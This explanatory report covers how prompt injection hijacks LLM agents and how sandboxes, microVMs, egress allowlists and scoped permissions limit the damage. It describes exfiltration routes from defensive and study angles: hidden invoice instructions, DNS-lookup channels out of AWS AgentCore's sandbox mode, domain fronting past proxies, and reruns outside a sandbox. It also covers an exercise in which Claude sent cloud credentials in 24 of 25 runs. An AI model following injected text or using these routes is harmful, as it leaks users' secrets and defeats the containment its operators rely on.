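# Runtime and Hardware Isolation as a Limit on the Damage from Prompt Injection

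## Prompt injection, the damage it can do, and what isolation is for

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls choosing the name, which dates from 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. The text can arrive through the user, for example when someone persuades the user to paste it in (direct injection), or in content the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a source code file (indirect injection). Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which people trick a chatbot into saying something that embarrasses its vendor.

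For a chatbot that can only produce text, the worst outcome of an injection is usually a bad answer. An injection can do more damage through an agent, which is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Those actions can include deleting a folder or sending a message in the user's name.

### How a sentence in a document becomes an action

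*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) breaks the agent loop into six steps. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may then fetch supporting documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Other software executes the call. The result is added as text to the model's context, and the loop starts again.

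The weakness is that the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool's output as one sequence of text. Developers put separators between the parts, but as Wang and colleagues explain, the model still processes the whole as a unit and can treat a stranger's sentence as if it came from the user.

Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it. A programmer can send a query and its data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that a model has no internal category of "data" or "instruction". It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text so far. Developers can train a model to give some passages priority, but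 the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish data from instructions, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

### Three places to put a boundary

Isolation is a boundary, enforced outside the model, on what a program can read, change or contact. It assumes that the model is vulnerable to prompt injection. The boundary can be drawn in three quite different places, which discussions of "secure" agents often treat as the same. The invented example below shows how they differ.

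A bookkeeper asks an agent to collect the month's supplier invoices from a mailbox and enter the amounts in a spreadsheet. One invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for whoever processes the document to find the firm's customer list and email it to an outside address.

The first layer is the hardware that computes the model's output, usually processors in someone else's data centre. The invoice text arrives there with the bookkeeper's request, and the injection in it causes the model to produce a tool call that searches for the customer list. If the processors provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region whose memory even the host's operating system cannot read, and attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of which software was loaded there, the data centre's staff cannot read the invoice. The model still produces the hijacked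 tool call, because the injection entered as ordinary input and the hardware correctly computed the model's response to it. A TEE protects against whoever controls the machine, but the invoice's author can carry out this attack without controlling it.

The next barrier is the environment where the agent's code runs. If the code runs in a sandbox (a restricted environment) that contains only the invoices and the spreadsheet, the search finds no customer list and the attack fails. If the list is in the same folder, the search succeeds, and the remaining barrier is egress control, a rule on which outside destinations a program may contact. Egress control is commonly an allowlist, where the developer names the permitted destinations and the system refuses all others. Code in the sandbox then cannot upload the list to a server the attacker chooses.

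But the agent also has a tool for the bookkeeper's mail account, which it needed to collect the invoices. That account has authority in the third place, the remote service. The mail provider's servers deliver the message in response to a request with valid credentials, and the sandbox around the code plays no part. A narrower permission on the account (reading without sending) could stop the message. So could a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that carries out approved requests on the agent's behalf and could refuse an unknown recipient. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article for the security company Sophos, states that sandboxing offers no protection against abuse of the tools and credentials that the agent needs for its job. The theft is also hard to find afterwards, because the log contains only a successful, authorised call, according to Anthropic's *How we contain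 Claude across products* (May 2026).

### Six kinds of damage

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything a hijacked agent could read, change or contact. The term is useful but coarse, because a boundary that prevents one kind of harm may not prevent another. It therefore helps to distinguish six kinds of harm.

- Disclosure of data. The agent reveals something to a person not entitled to it; sending the data out is called exfiltration. Willison cites a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments by strangers, read private code, and publish proposed changes. A comment with an injection in it could therefore bring private code out into the open.
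- Loss or alteration of files. The invoice could just as well have asked the agent to delete the spreadsheet, or to replace one supplier's bank details with another's.
- Misuse of accounts. The agent acts with the user's authority on some service. In Willison's example, an email asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox.
- Persistence. The injection leaves something in a file, memory or setting that acts after the session has ended. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a back door that loads with every new session.
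- Spread to other systems. One agent's output becomes another's input and carries the instructions along. Willison (2026), in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and so changed what the recipients did. Green's point is that email or shared documents could serve as well as a package store, and that the ingredients are those of a worm.
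- Corrupted answers. The agent does nothing forbidden and reports something false. The NCSC's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.

These kinds of damage can overlap. A changed setting can be both alteration and persistence, and stolen credentials can lead to misuse of accounts. The last kind is the hardest for isolation to prevent. The recruiter's model read a file and wrote a score, both of which it was supposed to do, so restrictions on file or network access would not have blocked it.

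### Why developers do not rely on prevention alone

Models have become much harder to hijack. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adjust the text based on earlier failures, they succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases.

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 10,000 independent attempts will produce about ten successes, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^10,000, or less than one in 20,000. A popular agent reads many documents. The true success rate per hostile document is probably lower than one in a thousand, because few contain an attack as good as a professional tester's, but the attacker chooses how many to send out.

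If attempts on a target were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Anthropic measured 5 to 6%. Rounding alone might explain this gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.057% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.5% after 100 attempts, but it cannot explain the gaps for other models. The table below compares the published rates with those predicted by independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for the oldest model, VentureBeat those for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) those for the two most recent.

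| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
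| Claude Opus 5, newer indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

In every row the measured figure is lower than the prediction, so the attempts are not independent. The most likely reason is that successes are clustered, with a few combinations of task and wording working repeatedly and most never working. If seven targets in a hundred gave way 1.43% of the time and the other 93 never did, the average single attempt would succeed 0.1% of the time, and 100 attempts would succeed against about 5.3% of targets, which is close to what Anthropic found. Clustering helps a well-defended target under repeated attack, but an attacker who has found a weak spot can reuse it against other users of the same model. It changes how successes are distributed across targets, while the expected total remains ten in 10,000 attempts.

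Opus 5's 0.2% and Opus 4.7's 0.1% come from different tests, so the higher figure does not show a decline. TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced Agent Red Teaming after Claude models came close to a perfect score on the older test. Other companies' models did much worse on the new test in July 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security.

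The setting matters at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in the graphical setting shown in the table, attackers got through 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt even with safeguards on, as VentureBeat reported. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and that bound holds only if the scenarios are a fair sample of what real attackers will try.

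These benchmark rates all concern hostile text that the model has some chance of recognising as foreign. The model can lose that chance when the text comes through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt's set-up steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences judge actions by what the user wants, and here the user had in effect asked for the credentials to be sent. Anthropic concluded that only protections in the environment could have helped, namely egress control and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach.

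Separate filters and guard programs have not solved the problem either. McKerchar cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers got past all 12 of the defences they tried. Wang and colleagues ran eight defences on tasks where the agent must take some of its direction from what it reads, such as a configuration file, and found none that combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. The stricter ones, which restrict the agent's actions, used up to three times as much computation as an undefended agent or refused so early that complex tasks became impossible. Good scores on other benchmarks can therefore mislead, because a defence can earn them by ignoring all outside content, which leaves the agent unable to do tasks that depend on that content.

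### Older versions of the problem

The theory of running programs that one does not fully trust predates language models by half a century. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program, the "service", that belongs to someone else. Lampson thought it was largely settled how to keep the service away from files the customer had not granted it. The confinement problem is how to ensure that the service cannot pass its owner the data it needs to do its work. A hijacked agent is like the service, with the user as the customer and the attacker in place of the owner.

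Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three categories. Storage channels are files and other stored state that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill, in which a dishonest service could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are side effects not intended to carry information, such as the load that the service puts on the computer, which another program can measure. Much clever work has since gone into covert channels, but agents have rarely needed them to leak data. A mail tool or a web request is a legitimate channel that can carry an entire customer list, and Anthropic says that in the two incidents that taught its engineers the most, the data left by a permitted path.

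The simplest of Lampson's rules is total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program. He rejected it as "quite impractical". For legitimate channels he proposed masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines what goes into them. For example, the customer works out the bill from a published price list. For the bookkeeper, masking would mean fixing the recipient and wording of every message beforehand. That is feasible for a payment reminder but defeats the purpose of an agent that writes letters. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, so that it could not collect data and release it later. An agent with long-term memory violates this condition by design.

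Lampson also mentioned, but set aside, the risk that a service may do its job badly. He saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, though he noted that the customer would at least have the incorrect output as evidence. Prompt injection that corrupts an agent's answers does the same harm, but having the output now helps less. Someone who asks an agent to summarise forty CVs does so to avoid reading them, and so may not notice that the summary is wrong.

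The second classic idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf.

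His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would use one token for its statistics and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not direct any output there. An agent with a mailbox has a worse version of the compiler's problem. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. The compiler's programmers could rewrite it to state which authority it was using, but nobody knows how to make a model do this reliably. Capabilities still help because they are enforced outside the model, so even a confused agent cannot use a token it does not hold.

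That is one application of least privilege, a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, so that an accident or error does limited harm. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with read-only access to a database, which a company can deploy far more widely than one that can write to it. The principle is hard to apply to agents because people buy them for open-ended jobs, and nobody knows in advance which privileges such a job will require.

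### Current advice on limiting the harm

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known attempt to turn these ideas into a rule for non-specialists. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker cannot complete the theft if any one of the three is missing. Willison added that the ways to communicate are almost limitless, since loading an image or showing the user a link can be enough, and that people create the combination by accident when they connect tools from different makers.

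The trifecta covers only disclosure. An agent with no outside communication can still damage the files it works on, store a malicious note for its next session, or give a false answer. McKerchar describes a broader version, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things externally. He concedes that the agents people want tend to need all three.

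The NCSC's advice assumes that some injections will succeed. David C tells designers to judge an injection's impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Alongside any effort to keep hostile text out, deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software with fixed rules and no language model, should limit what the system can do. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's invoice would then have no access to the mailbox, because the stranger has none. Designers should also log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

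The fixed rules need something to enforce them, and five forms of isolation do most of that work:

- A process sandbox: the operating system restricts which files and network connections a particular program may use.
- A user-space kernel: an intermediate program answers the code's requests to the operating system, so that few of them reach the real one.
- A virtual machine (VM): a simulated computer with its own operating system, which a hypervisor (the software that runs such machines) and features of the processor keep apart from the host.
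- A TEE: the processor shields a region of memory from everything else on the machine.
- A separate computer: the agent gets hardware of its own, with only the files and accounts that somebody chooses to put there.

A TEE protects the program inside it from the machine's owner, whereas the other four kinds of isolation mainly contain a misbehaving program. A hijacked agent can therefore reach just as much from inside a TEE as it could without one.

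## Hosted code interpreters that run code in a disposable container

A code interpreter is a service that runs programs written by a language model. If a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for the average of a column, for example, the model can write a short program to calculate it instead of guessing. Malicious instructions in a cell may have influenced the program, so providers treat it as untrusted. They run it on their own machines and delete the environment when the session ends. Code execution in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, works this way, as does Amazon Web Services' (AWS) AgentCore Code Interpreter, which companies build into their own agents.

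### Containers, and what gVisor adds

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware, and a program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file or send data. A container is a group of programs to which the kernel gives a separate set of files, processes and network connections, so that from the inside it looks like a small computer.

Containers start quickly and use few resources because they share the host's kernel, but this sharing is also their weakness. Linux accepts more than 300 kinds of system call, and a bug in how it handles one of them can give code in a container control of the whole machine. E2B, which sells sandboxes based on virtual machines and so has an interest in the comparison, describes a 2026 Linux flaw called Copy Fail. Code in one container could use it to change the in-memory copies of files that every other container on the machine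 was using.

gVisor, open-source software from Google, puts another kernel between the container and the host. It works like this:

1. The program in the container makes a system call, for example to open a file.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel acts on it.
3. gVisor's own kernel handles the call. This kernel is an ordinary program without special privileges (it runs in "user space"), and it has its own code for files, memory, processes and networking.
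4. If gVisor needs something from the real machine, such as more memory, it makes a system call of its own to the host. It uses only a limited set of calls, and a Linux filter called seccomp blocks the rest.

gVisor intercepts the program's system calls and handles most of them in its own kernel, so few reach the host's kernel, and none reach it directly. To break out, an attacker would normally need one bug in gVisor's kernel and another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still reach. Each intercepted call takes longer, and some programs that rely on unusual Linux features don't run at all.

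Anthropic runs code from claude.ai conversations in a gVisor container on isolated servers, with a filesystem that lasts for one session. A hijacked program cannot delete the user's photographs, because the container has no access to the user's disk. It also cannot leave a file in the container for a later session. This isolation makes Claude less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and can work only on what the user brings to the conversation.

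The design mainly protects the provider. Anthropic's engineers say they aimed to isolate customers from one another and from the company's infrastructure. Most of their security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring networks and deciding how internal services should identify themselves to each other. They focused their review on the newer parts they had written themselves, because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attack.

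The container gives less protection to the user in the conversation. If she uploads a payroll file and a document containing an injection, both are in the same container, and gVisor does not stop a program processing the document from reading the payroll file. The container also does not restrict claude.ai's connectors, which link the chat to outside services under the user's own account.

### A sandbox that could still look up names

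AgentCore's interpreter isolates code more strongly than a container does. AWS uses Firecracker to run each session in a new microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. This isolation can still fail. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports a newly confirmed flaw in KVM, the part of Linux on which Firecracker relies. The weakness that researchers found in AgentCore was in its network settings, and exploiting it did not require breaking out of the microVM.

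Customers choose among three network modes. Public mode gives the code full internet access, and VPC mode connects it to a private network that the customer configures. AWS originally advertised the third, sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access". According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), code in this mode could not connect to an outside server but could still look up the server's name.

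A domain name system (DNS) lookup is enough to carry data out of a container. To find a site's numerical address, a computer sends the site's name to a resolver. If the resolver has no stored answer, it passes the query on to a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner then receives any stolen data included in the name and can send an instruction back in the address returned. This is closer to one of Lampson's covert channels than to a legitimate channel, because lookups are meant to find addresses, not deliver messages.

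BeyondTrust's research team, Phantom Labs, built a two-way channel on this principle and used it to run commands in the sandbox and read the results. Each lookup carried at most 60 characters of encoded output, or about 45 bytes, so the 228-byte customer file in the demonstration needed six lookups. A 100-megabyte database would need more than two million, which makes the channel slow for bulk theft, but a single lookup can carry a password.

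The attacker first has to get code into the interpreter. In BeyondTrust's scenario, the victim's agent receives a data file containing the attacker's instructions. If the agent puts the file's text into the model's context, the model may write the attacker's program instead of the analysis. BeyondTrust gives no success rate for this step, which depends on the model and on how the developer built the agent. A compromised package could also get malicious code into the interpreter without prompt injection, and the interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party packages.

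### The role decided what there was to take

How much harm an open channel can do depends on the data within its reach. In AgentCore, that data depended on the interpreter's cloud role, a set of permissions that AWS attaches to a program so it can use other AWS services. The role in the demonstration could read files in S3, Amazon's storage service, where the researchers had put invented customer records, payment keys and revenue figures. They extracted all of it. If the role had had no permissions, the same channel could have leaked only the contents of the session.

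Customers can easily give the interpreter a role with more access than it needs. AWS lets it use roles written for other parts of AgentCore, which may need to read stored passwords even though the interpreter does not. BeyondTrust also found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit granted read access to every S3 storage area in the account and full access to the customer's DynamoDB databases and everything in Secrets Manager, where companies keep passwords and keys.

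Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, independently found the same opening and reported it to AWS in November 2025. The team writes that users often gave sandboxed interpreters powerful roles they would never have given one in public mode, because they trusted the word "sandbox". If that is right, users' trust in the isolation increased the damage an attack could do.

Unit 42 also showed that code in the microVM could read the role's own credentials, which the lookups could then carry out of the sandbox. An attacker with those credentials can usually call AWS from any computer. The sandbox's limits on which services the code can contact don't apply there, so only the role's permissions restrict what the attacker can do.

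### AWS's reply and the position now

In September 2025, AWS reproduced the finding in BeyondTrust's first report within three days. It deployed a fix on 1 November but later told the researchers that it had withdrawn it "due to other factors". In December it decided not to attempt another fix and instead changed the documentation to say that sandbox mode offers "limited external network access". AWS said publicly that its services were operating as expected, that sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach S3, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode. It had nonetheless given the finding a high severity score, 7.5 out of 10.

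The argument about S3 was only partly right, because code that uses S3 needs to look up only Amazon's own addresses, not outside ones. AWS evidently came to accept this, since it closed the route on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust's public disclosure. AWS's *Resource management* now describes sandbox mode as giving limited access to AWS services and names S3 as the one the interpreter can use. An earlier revision, quoted by Unit 42, also listed DNS resolution.

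An outside test supports the claim that the route is closed. For *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala ran the same code in all three modes on 26 April, using his own account in AWS's Frankfurt region. In sandbox mode, Amazon's domain names resolved, outside names did not, and only S3 accepted a connection. He says code could still copy data into an attacker's S3 storage if the role's permissions allowed it, but he did not test this.

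VPC mode did worse than Gebala expected. His private network had no route to the internet, yet outside names still resolved because Amazon's standard resolver forwards lookups for the network. When he added a DNS firewall with an allowlist of Amazon names, the outside lookups failed. He did not set up a server to receive stolen data, so he showed that the DNS path was open, but not that data had travelled along it. The results also come from a single person's test on one day.

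In March, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* quoted a security specialist who told administrators to move critical data from sandbox mode to VPC mode immediately. Changing the mode alone would not have stopped the DNS leak. AWS had told Unit 42 that customers could block DNS leaks in VPC mode with a DNS firewall, but a customer who switched without adding one would still have had the leak after it stopped in sandbox mode in April. An automated check could miss this, because the rule described in AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* looks only at the mode and marks interpreters in public or sandbox mode as non-compliant. An interpreter in VPC mode without a DNS firewall would pass.

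Other vendors have had trouble with the same kind of boundary. Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) reports that in October the start-up AIR got data past the allowlist of Vercel Sandbox, a competing service. AIR used a crafted certificate to make an approved server contact the attacker's server. Vercel told AIR it needed time to find a patch and did not immediately respond to Smalley. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a stricter setting that denies all outbound traffic, including lookups, but the default allows unrestricted internet access.

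### Removing the routes altogether

OpenAI takes a blunter approach in ChatGPT, offering an optional setting that turns off many of the features through which data could leave. It launched the setting for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The restrictions are deterministic safeguards of the kind the NCSC recommends.

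Fetching a live web page can leak data in much the same way as a lookup, because the page's address can contain the data. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The user may get outdated results or none.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also disables ChatGPT's research feature (Deep Research) and its agent mode, and users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, use the network. ChatGPT may not show images from the web, and it cannot download files for analysis, though it can still work on uploaded files. OpenAI says most people don't need the setting and intends it for those who handle sensitive data. Willison (2026), whose "lethal trifecta" includes a way to communicate externally, wrote that the setting "looks really good to me".

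Lockdown Mode leaves some routes open. In workspaces that a company manages, administrators decide which connected apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them against actions that write something an attacker might see. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and personal users can switch the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot get out, and says that injections can still reach the model through uploaded files and stored pages.

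### The six kinds of damage

Disposable environments were most effective at limiting spread to other systems. Neither BeyondTrust nor Unit 42 reports reaching another customer's session or data. Unit 42 found that code in the microVM could write to AWS's own storage, but only to one location, which AWS uses for logs. Separation is weaker between agents of the same customer. Unit 42 describes a second part of its research in which an attacker uses AgentCore's default identities and permissions to compromise other agents in the account.

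Attackers also find it harder to persist, because anything left in the container or microVM is deleted when the session ends, but data stored elsewhere survives. Code running under a role that can write to S3 could leave a poisoned file for a later session to read, and a user might download a spreadsheet containing an injection and give it to another agent. Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory, so it would not remove a malicious note already saved there.

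Running code in a disposable container protects the user's original files from loss or alteration, because the code works on uploaded copies. It does not protect cloud data. AWS's starter role could only read S3, but it had full access to DynamoDB, so an attacker who stole its credentials could have deleted or changed database records.

Neither gVisor nor a microVM stops a confused deputy from misusing accounts, so the useful limit is a role with few permissions, or none.

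AgentCore's isolation failed to prevent data disclosure. Until April 2026, an injection that got code running in sandbox mode could send out anything the role allowed it to read. The microVM worked as designed throughout, which is why Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* argues that an attacker may not need to break out of one.

None of these measures protects the accuracy of the answer. An injection in a sales spreadsheet could make the model write a program that leaves out refunds, and the user would get the wrong total.

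## Coding agents in an operating-system sandbox on the developer's machine

Most developers keep their project files on their own computers, where coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run. These agents read and edit the files and run shell commands, the typed instructions programmers use to build and test software. A shell command normally has all of the user's permissions, so it can open private documents, read the files where other programs store passwords, and contact any server. Both companies use a process sandbox to limit what these commands can do.

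### Approval fatigue

Claude Code launched with a simpler defence. It could read files freely but had to ask the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Developers can usually judge such requests because they know what the commands do. Within weeks, however, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Users approved about 93% of the requests.

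The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a perfectly attentive user would also approve most requests. The rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests people approve, which is what matters for security. It does show that users approve nearly every request, which is poor training for spotting the rare one they should refuse.

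Anthropic then added a sandbox in which commands can read files and change those in the project folder, but have no network access unless someone grants it. Commands that stay within these limits can run without a prompt, and Anthropic says the number of prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions rather than safety. The hope is that people will read the remaining prompts more carefully because there are fewer of them and many concern something outside the sandbox's limits, but Anthropic doesn't report how often people approve them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also cites approval fatigue as a reason for confining Codex.

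Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. Anthropic doubts that this will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

Both companies also let a model answer approval prompts in the user's place. Anthropic's version, auto mode, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, where the agent does more than the user wanted. Those figures don't measure resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

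### How the kernel enforces a process sandbox

When a program asks to open a file or a network connection, the kernel normally checks only whether the user is allowed to. A process sandbox adds a second set of rules for a running program (a process). These rules also apply to every process the program starts, including scripts, as Anthropic notes in its description of the sandbox.

This inheritance is the sandbox's main advantage over checking commands before they run. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (AI Red Team, January 2026) explains that an agent's software can inspect a command beforehand but cannot monitor what the command's subprocesses do afterwards. An attacker can therefore bypass a list of forbidden commands by having a permitted program call a forbidden one. The kernel, however, receives the request for a file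 or connection regardless of which program makes it.

On macOS, both agents use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the system. The agent's software starts each command with a profile, a set of rules about files and connections, and the kernel blocks requests that break those rules.

Linux has no single equivalent, so developers combine several parts:

- Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. A process in its own mount namespace may find that a folder is read-only or missing. A process in its own network namespace may have no connection to the real network.
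- Bubblewrap is a program that sets up the namespaces and then starts the command inside them. It doesn't need administrator rights.
- Seccomp, which gVisor also uses, filters system calls. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that stops commands from using Unix sockets, the channels through which programs on one machine communicate. Some sockets lead to powerful services, such as the one that controls Docker containers, and access to that service amounts to control of the machine.
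- Landlock lets a process give up access to parts of the filesystem, for itself and for everything it starts.

Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (November 2025) found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network access. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

A process sandbox starts quickly and needs little setup, but the confined command still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let it escape, as with ordinary containers. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends gVisor or a separate VM to anyone who needs protection from such an escape.

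### One command, step by step

Suppose a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox and asks the agent to repair a project she has downloaded. One of the project's files contains a prompt injection. The model produces a tool call for a command that would read the private key she uses to log in to her company's servers and send it to a host she has never contacted.

1. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox. If she has chosen to approve sandboxed commands automatically, she sees no prompt.
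2. The command asks the kernel to open the key file, and the kernel allows it. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can by default read almost the whole disk, including files that contain credentials.
3. The command tries to contact the unknown host directly and fails. On Linux its network namespace has no connection to the outside, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks the attempt.
4. The command can still ask a proxy, a mediator that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to pass on network requests. The proxy compares the host's name with an allowlist, which is empty at first. Claude Code then asks the developer whether to allow the host.
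5. If she refuses, the key stays on her computer. If she agrees, the attacker receives it.

The name lookups that carried data out of AgentCore's sandbox mode should not work here, because the command cannot send a lookup over the network itself, and the proxy looks up a name only after confirming it is on the allowlist.

The fourth step still depends on the developer's attention. She or her employer can turn on a strict allowlist, which makes the proxy refuse all unlisted hosts without asking. If the strict allowlist is off and Claude Code is running in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the proxy lets commands contact unlisted hosts.

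A command that the sandbox blocks may still run outside it. Docker, most database clients and some other tools don't work in the sandbox, so the model can ask to rerun a failed command outside. The developer usually has to approve this, but any rule she has already set to allow that type of command also approves the retry. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired developer's click can get a command past the sandbox in this way. A setting turns these retries off.

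The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. MCP servers, add-on programs that give an agent more tools, run with the user's full access if they are on her machine, so they can read the key file even when a rule blocks sandboxed commands from reading it. For people who want everything behind one boundary, Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container, a VM or a wider version of the same sandbox.

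With Codex, the command would normally fail at the third step. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access by default, and Codex must ask before running one that needs it.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Files that commands can read | Almost the whole disk | Files outside the project as well as inside |
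| Files that commands can change | Project folder and a temporary folder | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Network | User decides on each new host | Off; user can approve a command that needs it |
| Windows, without the Linux subsystem | No sandbox | Separate Windows sandbox |

By default, Claude Code has permission prompts but no sandbox. Even with the sandbox turned on, it runs commands outside the sandbox if a required component is missing, unless another setting is enabled to make it quit instead. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen policy.

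Working without a network is not always practical. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it requires the sandbox but allows connections to expected destinations, with approval needed for unfamiliar ones. This setup is closer to Claude Code's than to the Codex default.

### Secrets that commands can still read

Both products restrict changing files much more tightly than reading them, because programs and libraries are scattered across the disk and an agent that couldn't read them would get little done. But an attacker needs only a copy of a key, so if commands can read the key, only the network boundary can prevent the theft.

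That boundary has weaknesses. If the developer allows a large site such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account, an attacker may be able to receive data there. The proxy also relies on the host name supplied by the command and by default doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't detect domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted host on the outside of an encrypted request and a different one inside.

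In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* told users that after a successful injection "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure", though it described both of these weaknesses further down. The current documentation describes sandboxing as "not a complete isolation boundary".

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude stole this kind of secret, an employee's Amazon cloud credentials, in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, which a researcher had emailed to the employee, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked on Claude, not how many employees would have fallen for the email.

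Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have acted the same way. The model's defences could not help, because the instructions came through the user. A permission prompt would have been little better, because it would have gone to the employee whom the researcher had just persuaded to run the text.

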